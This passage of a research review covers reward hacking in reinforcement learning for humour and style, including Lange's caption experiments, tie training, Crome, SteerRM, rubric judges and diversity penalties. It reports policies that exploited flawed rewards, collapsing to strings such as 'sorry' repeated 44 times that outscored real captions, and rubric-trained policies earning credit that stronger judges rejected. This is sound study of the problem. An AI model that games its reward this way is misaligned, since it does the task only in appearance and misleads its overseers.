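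The table shows how often ten captions from the small model Mistral-7B beat ten median-ranked human entries, as judged by GPT-4 models. The overall comparison uses all ten captions from each side, and the other uses only the best one from each.

| Method | Wins overall | Wins with best caption |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 13.2% |
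| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the reward but not the win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model can rank ordinary captions but gives wrong scores to the unfamiliar ones that training produces. With only 91 cartoons, differences of a few points mean little, but the difference from DPO on the best caption is large.

Reinforcement learning left the variety of the captions' wording almost unchanged and slightly increased the variety of their meaning, while best-of-N reduced both. These measures give no sign of a severe collapse in variety, but they only compare the ten captions for the same cartoon, so they would miss a favourite word that appeared once in every set of ten.

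A master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), gives much clearer evidence of what such a reward can learn. Lange trained a reward model on the same contest's ratings. On new pairs of captions that clearly differed in funniness, it picked people's favourite 65% of the time. Its ranking of all the captions for a cartoon agreed only weakly with people's. The average correlation of 0.129 (Kendall's τ) means it put about 56% of pairs in the right order.

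Some of the reward model's preferences had nothing to do with humour. It gave lower scores to captions containing the @ character, which usually came before the submitter's name. When Lange removed the character and the text after it from 642 captions, their scores rose by 0.38 on average. The reward model also favoured short, conventional sentences. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, people preferred "Pachydermatologists", but the reward model gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray."

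Lange then trained a caption writer with GRPO, using this reward, a second reward for being surprising but relevant, or both. At the original learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, more than 70% of the captions were identical to those from before reinforcement learning. In 920 rankings, 46 people put human captions first 66% of the time and were about equally likely to prefer the captions from before and after training.

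With a learning rate 100 times as high, the average score under the human-trained reward rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the policy wrote the same string for all 44 test cartoons. Under different rewards, these strings included "myth" repeated over and over, blank space, and "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle". Policies trained for surprise and relevance ended up writing a string of "sorry" repeated 44 times, and the human-trained reward model also scored that string above real captions.

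Lange's reward had the same flaws at every learning rate, but they affected the output only when the policy could change enough to exploit them. Larson's policy may have avoided the missed emoji for a similar reason. A run without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound. To check that the training code worked, Lange also rewarded captions for reaching a minimum length, and that reward rose by 26%.

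The repeated "sorry" differs from the goblins in OpenAI's models because no rater is likely to have preferred it. The reward model was trained only on captions that people wrote as jokes, so it had not learned to score nonsense low. To correct this, Lange added nonsense captions with a score of zero to the training data. The new reward model separated them from real captions almost perfectly during training, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81% to 62%. In later checks, strings like the repeated "sorry" still outscored natural captions.

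Lange's other task is closer to a test of single words, because the policy had to make a news headline funny by replacing one word. After learning to imitate human edits, but before reinforcement learning, the policy already favoured "dog" (101 uses), "hair" (82) and "toupee" (56). "Hair" and "toupee" came from jokes about Donald Trump's hair, but the policy also used them in unrelated headlines. Every version of the policy changed "terrorist attack" to "terrorist toupee" in a headline about averting an attack, and the reward model gave the result a high score.

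Training on the human-trained reward alone barely changed these habits, with "dog" rising to 104 and "hair" to 89. Adding the surprise reward, or using it alone, raised "hair" to about 125 and reduced the variety of words further. Most of the repetition in this experiment came from imitation, and the originality reward increased it more than the funniness reward did. The originality reward scored each headline separately, so a word repeated across headlines could still count as original.

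### Whether human ratings make the reward less lexical

Human ratings seem to help a model predict which jokes people prefer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, asked GPT-4o to choose between a caption from a contest's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. With corrected cartoon descriptions, it was right 73% of the time, and explanations of the jokes from a reasoning model raised this to 76%. Telling it to adopt the tastes of typical *New Yorker* readers made little difference. Fine-tuning on the crowd's choices raised accuracy to 84.7%.

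Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, found an even larger gap. They had a language model compare jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, then fitted the weight of each feature to human choices. They compared this method with asking a language model which joke was better.

| Source of the human choices | Simple LLM judge | Features weighted by human choices |
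|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 41% | 83% |
| Paid raters | 32% | 64% |
| Visitors to a joke-comparison site | 37% | 77% |

The judge's figures are puzzling because they are below the 50% that guessing would give. If the judge always named a winner, picking the joke it rejected would have matched the paid raters' choice 68% of the time, which is better than the fitted model did. Either the judge consistently preferred jokes that people disliked, or some of its answers were counted as errors for another reason, such as declaring a tie. The table is therefore poor evidence of how well an LLM judge understands jokes.

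The fitted models also learned the tastes of particular audiences. The one fitted to Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on Reddit jokes but only 51% to 52% of the time on the other two sets. Larson found a similar problem with Jestimator, a scorer trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. On office conversations, its rankings tended to run opposite to the audience model's, perhaps because a reward learned from captions may favour the wrong kind of joke for that setting. Larson later reviewed replies personally, and the choices that were not ties favoured the audience model, but one person's judgements are not enough to establish which scorer was better.

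Human raters also disagree. According to Zhang and colleagues, crowd workers preferred captions by Claude 3 Opus to top-ten human entries 35.4% of the time, while a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* did so only 1.6% of the time. The editor found AI captions too wordy. A reward trained on the workers' choices would presumably penalise wordiness less than one trained on the editor's.

A reward that agrees better with people may still depend just as much on particular words. Zhou and colleagues describe learning an audience's taste as largely a statistical matter of identifying the types of joke it likes, and a model could do some of that by recognising vocabulary. They did not test for this by editing the captions. The 17 features that Tikhonov and Ivanov used limit this problem, because a word can affect the result only by changing a feature's score. But a language model assigns those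 scores, and it might still rate a punchline as clearer if the text includes "Haha!"

An LLM judge may have one advantage over a reward model trained only on captions, because it was trained on far more kinds of text. In a follow-up to the joke experiment with GPT-4.1, a reader rewarded a model for writing unfunny jokes, and the model produced one syllable of gibberish repeated dozens of times. The judge, o4-mini, gave this 10 out of 10 for unfunniness, whereas Lange's reward model scored the repeated "sorry" above real captions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the gibberish came with an explanation of how unfunny it was.

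How developers use the scores may matter as much as where the scores come from. Tikhonov and Ivanov used theirs only to choose among 50 candidate jokes, so no policy could learn to exploit them. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish in a humour-writing contest at SemEval, a series of shared tasks for language researchers. Each joke had to include given words or relate to a given headline, and people compared the entries in pairs.

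Even so, selection added little. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts tied for first place in every part of the contest. Most of the elaborate systems, some of which used reinforcement learning, beat it only marginally, if at all.

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with human preferences to train a model to choose captions rather than write them. When the model picked the caption that the crowd preferred, it earned a reward, plus extra points for reasoning that was well written and referred to the picture. Their largest model reached 76.1% accuracy. A policy cannot earn the main reward by adding "Haha!" to its answer, because the crowd has already rated both captions. A policy that writes its own jokes lacks this protection, because a reward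 model has to score captions that nobody has rated.

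## Remedies, and whether they keep the trait

A remedy for a lexical proxy should pass two tests. It passes the cue test if the repaired reward gives a reply about the same score with or without the word. It passes the trait test if the reward still gives higher scores to replies that careful raters judge to have more of the trait. In the invented example of the phone that loses charge overnight, "raccoon" should stop adding 0.8 points to the joke and 1.1 to the plain reply, but the joke should still score higher than the plain reply. The cue test means little by itself because a reward that gave every reply the same score would pass it.

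### Fixes aimed at particular words

The simplest remedies work from a list of words. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data and banned them in Codex's prompt, and Larson stripped laughter from conversations before scoring them. A ban in the prompt leaves the reward unchanged, so it fails the cue test even if users never see the word again. Stripping a cue before scoring removes the credit for it, but only if the cue is on the list, and Larson's filter missed several emoji.

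A policy can also start overusing a word that nobody has listed. Suppose the reward favours creatures in general and developers remove the credit for "raccoon" alone. If "possum" appears in 0.2% of replies and still earns 0.405 points, training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would raise its share to about 10%. The developers could add "possum" to the list, but the reward would still favour other creatures, such as badgers.

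Filtering out a list of words can also remove the trait. A filter that removes every mention of "raccoon" also removes the joke about the phone that "lives like a raccoon", and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Laughter is easier to filter, because "Haha!" can be deleted without leaving a sentence incomplete, which usually isn't true of a noun.

### Training on ties

Training on ties changes what the reward model learns about the cue. A tie here is a pair of equally good replies that differ only in spurious features. The procedure has four steps:

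1. Take the winning reply from an ordinary preference pair.
2. Make a copy in which only the cue changes, such as "everyone gets some rest" for "every raccoon gets some rest".
3. Label each version the winner equally often, by tossing a coin or by including the pair both ways round.
4. Add these pairs to the ordinary ones and train as usual.

If the model gives the raccoon version a lead of 0.8 points, it predicts that version will win 69% of the time. A comparison labelled as a loss then pushes the lead down with a gradient of size 0.69, while one labelled as a win pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.31. Balanced labels therefore shrink the lead towards zero. They don't change the model's weight for playfulness, as long as the model scores both versions as equally playful.

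The ordinary pairs keep pulling the other way, so the result depends on how many ties there are. With t ties for every ordinary pair, the earlier approximation for the raccoon pairs becomes

weight on the cue ≈ 2(a − kb) / (1 + t − k²)

where a and b measure how far winning replies lead in the cue and the trait, and k measures how often the two go together. For the model that identifies the more playful reply 70% of the time (a = 0.2, b = 0.16, k = 0.2), the weights are as follows.

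| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on "raccoon" | Weight on the model's reading of playfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

As the word loses weight, the reading of playfulness gains some, so in this idealised case ties help on both tests.

Experiments also support this. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers tested a small network with the spurious correlations reversed. Its accuracy rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of a large enough training set. On the hotel task with reversed correlations, adding 30% ties raised Llama's accuracy from 64% to 87% if the tied hotels differed greatly in their irrelevant details, and to 77% if they differed little. Accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs hardly changed.

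### Choosing which ties to use

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both versions the same score. In their October 2026 follow-up, Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs and measure the gap between its scores for the two versions in each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest gaps, then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs plus those ties. Under their assumptions, a tie with a gap of m points helps in proportion to m × tanh(m/2), so a gap of 2 points helps about 12 times as much as a gap of 0.5. Another method, which needs more computation, estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients. It did about as well on hotels and slightly worse on a second task.

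That second task is the closest to a lexical proxy. The researchers took pairs of replies to risky requests, in which the safe reply is always the better one, and inserted small blue diamond emoji so that the safe reply usually had more of them. To make a tie, they deleted the diamonds from the safe reply. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct identified the better reply when the cues were no longer informative.

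| Task | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emoji | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Moya and colleagues also tested the models with the correlations reversed. Models trained with 500 selected ties scored 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emoji. This test is less informative by itself, because a model that had learned to penalise diamonds would also pass. On emoji, where the diamonds still predicted the winner, accuracy fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with all of them. Some loss is unavoidable there, because the model no longer uses a cue that helped.

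Adding ties reduced the gap only when the model was retrained from the start. Without ties, the model's scores for a safe reply with and without diamonds typically differed by about 4.5 points (the square root of the published mean squared gap). Training a new model with all 2,000 ties reduced this to 0.8. Continuing to train the old model on the same data improved its accuracy but widened the gap slightly, to 5.0. A developer who patches an existing reward model could therefore see better benchmark scores while the model still fails the cue test. Even the 0.8-point gap, though it covers up to eight diamonds, is twice the "raccoon" bonus that reinforcement learning amplified in the earlier example.

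### When the tie is not quite a tie

The researchers had added the diamonds themselves, so they knew that deleting them restored the original reply. In the theory behind tie training, Moya and colleagues similarly assume that changing only the cue never changes people's preferences. But removing a playful word from a joke may well change which reply people prefer.

Suppose adding "raccoon" makes a reply slightly funnier, but a developer labels the versions with and without the word as tied. With enough such ties, the reward model has to score both versions equally. It can give playfulness less weight, which makes it worse at the trait test, or it can deduct points for "raccoon" to cancel the playfulness the word adds, but then it will also penalise the word where it adds none.

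One way around this is to have people compare the versions and use their actual split instead of 50–50. If 69% find the raccoon version more playful, labelling it the winner 69% of the time teaches the model a lead of 0.8 points. If they split evenly, the pair is a tie. The raters would have to compare the versions carefully, because hasty raters may reproduce the original bias. In a discussion under the blog post, a co-author agreed that tie training cannot make a model better than the best judgement available for deciding what counts as a tie. It can still reduce the model's reliance on cues that mislead only a hasty judge.

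Rewriting a cue also requires knowing what it is, but according to the blog post, ties can weaken cues nobody has named, as long as some tied replies happen to differ in them. Developers could collect pairs of quite different replies that raters find equally playful, and balanced labels would then weaken the effect of every word that differs between them. This would work slowly for rare words. If "goblin" appears in 1% of replies, only about 2% of random pairs will have it in just one reply.

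Training on ties can also damage other abilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Versions of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability did not cause this loss.

### Teaching the reward model more about the trait

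A reward model relies on a cue partly because it detects the trait poorly, so another remedy is to train it to detect the trait better. Counterfactual data augmentation does this by rewriting answers to change a quality that matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method in which a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version of each answer.

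The rewriting may also change other things, since clearer answers are often longer. Crome therefore attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so the reward model learns to ignore whatever superficial differences remain, without anyone having to list the cues.

The researchers compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that labels pairs of replies to other prompts as ties. In their best setting, the ordinary model averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and Crome 87.8%. With the same base model, Crome also ranked replies more accurately than RRM after 21 of 23 changes meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

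Most of Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning. On the Chat category, which is probably the closest to a test of manner, Crome scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below the ordinary reward model in all six settings. These are small losses from very high scores, but they give no sign that the method improves judgements of tone.

For playfulness, a language model could write a wittier and a duller version of each reply. But a language model asked to make a reply more playful may well mention a goblin, and training on the new pairs would then strengthen the reward model's preference for goblins instead of weakening it.

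Crome relies on ties to correct such side effects, but these ties are also less suitable for a trait. An accurate answer is useless under the wrong question, whereas a joke about sleepless apps may still be funny under a question about boiling eggs. Labelling the joke a tie with a dull reply could teach the reward model to ignore playfulness. Ties between versions of a reply that differ only in whether they mention the goblin would be safer.

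### Switching off a cue inside the reward model

Sun and colleagues developed SteerRM, which corrects a reward model without retraining it. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of replies with identical wording, one with headings, lists and bold type and the other in plain text. They used sparse autoencoders to rank the model's internal features by how consistently they were more active for the formatted version. SteerRM sets the top ten to zero whenever the model scores a reply.

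They tested it on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the better formatting in Easy pairs and the worse formatting in Hard pairs. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones. It fell by only 1.0 point on pairs with matching formatting, so the models mostly kept their ability to judge content.

The cue test is less encouraging. A model that ignored presentation should do about equally well on Easy and Hard pairs, but SteerRM only narrowed the average gap between them from 42 points to about 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length.

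A cruder method shows why the features have to be specific. When the researchers subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain replies, one model began to favour plain text. Its accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested something closer to warmth, using 200 pairs of answers to maths and coding questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. One reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing its politeness features raised it to 66.0%, but these are changes of only nine and ten pairs. Politeness is also irrelevant to whether these answers are correct, so the test could not show what suppression would do to a reward for warmth. If the same features respond to both "glad to help" and consideration for the user, suppressing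 them would remove the reward for both.

### Rubrics for traits

A developer can use a rubric to spell out what they mean by a trait. For playfulness, the criteria might be that the joke makes a point about the user's problem and that it would still work if its oddest word were replaced. An LLM judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

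When criteria are added up, a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a joke about the user's problem is worth 3 points, and a playful image, informal wording and a friendly sign-off are worth 1 each. A witty reply with none of the extras gets 3 out of 6, and so does a plain reply that earns all three extras by ending "Sweet dreams, you raccoon!" Grouping criteria that must all be met would help, for instance by counting the image only if it is part of a joke about the problem.

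The judge also has to apply the criteria correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

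In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases, the judge had accepted text only because it was on the right topic. A judge of playfulness might similarly accept any mention of a creature as a joke. A better judge does not fully solve the problem. Even with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria about whether something is present, while accuracy, relevance and concision got worse. "Contains a playful image" is also a criterion about presence.

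According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly dropping some criteria at every training step so that the policy is never scored on the same rubric twice. This should make one badly written criterion harder to exploit. It would help less with the word "goblin" if it counts as playful, surprising and informal, because the word would still earn credit under whichever of those criteria remained.

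Developers already use written principles to shape an assistant's personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against the principles and revises them. Counting how often a fixed list of words appears in replies before and after such training would be a simple way to test whether written principles prevent verbal tics.

### Making repetition cost something

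None of these remedies deals with a joke that deserves its score once but becomes tiresome by the tenth time. For that, the reward has to compare a reply with the policy's other replies. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, do this for groups of stories written from the same prompt. Part of their reward falls when the same names recur:

name reward = (1 − average of (g − 1) / (G − 1))^h

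Here G is the number of stories in the group, g is the number that contain a given name, and h sets how sharply the reward falls. The average is taken over the names in the story. A similar rule could cover creature words. With h equal to 1 and "goblin" the only such word, a reply that mentioned a goblin in a group of eight would score 1 if no other reply did, and 0.29 if five others did.

An LLM judge also classifies each story by genre, style and tone, and the reward favours an even spread. A story earns the diversity reward only if it meets a minimum standard of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which compares each reply with five others, has a similar rule. It warns that a policy can exploit a reward for diversity alone by producing irrelevant or malformed text. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos report that their method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with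 the alternatives, while preserving overall quality.

The design would need changes before it could reward a trait. Its three tones are humorous, sombre and neutral, so a group of six humorous stories would get no reward for tone. A developer who wants every reply to be playful would have to drop the tone part, or the diversity reward would work against the trait.

Like the diversity rewards discussed earlier, the design compares only replies to the same prompt, so a policy could mention a goblin in one of every eight replies without penalty. Developers could instead count words across replies to many unrelated prompts and deduct c × ln(current rate / original rate) from the reward for each reply that uses a given word. In the earlier example, where a bonus of 0.405 raised "raccoon" from 1% of replies to 37%, setting c to 0.3 would hold it to about 2.7%. The reward model would still fail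 the cue test, but users would see the word far less often. The rule can't distinguish a tic from a word that became common because the replies improved, so somebody would have to check which words it suppressed.

### Tests on abstract traits

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on an abstract trait. They tested ties on hotels and emoji, Crome on general answer quality, SteerRM on formatting and a little politeness, and rubric-based training on medicine and science. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues covered features such as length and sycophancy. The stories are creative writing, but humour was only one of the categories to vary, not the quality the reward measured.

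The tests on humour were all partial. Larson did not check with a panel of raters whether filtering out the laughter made the reward track humour any better. Tikhonov and Ivanov used weighted features, which work much like a rubric, but did not swap words to see whether the scores changed. Lange did measure a remedy's effect on how well the reward model judged humour, and found that training on nonsense captions made the model less accurate on human ones.
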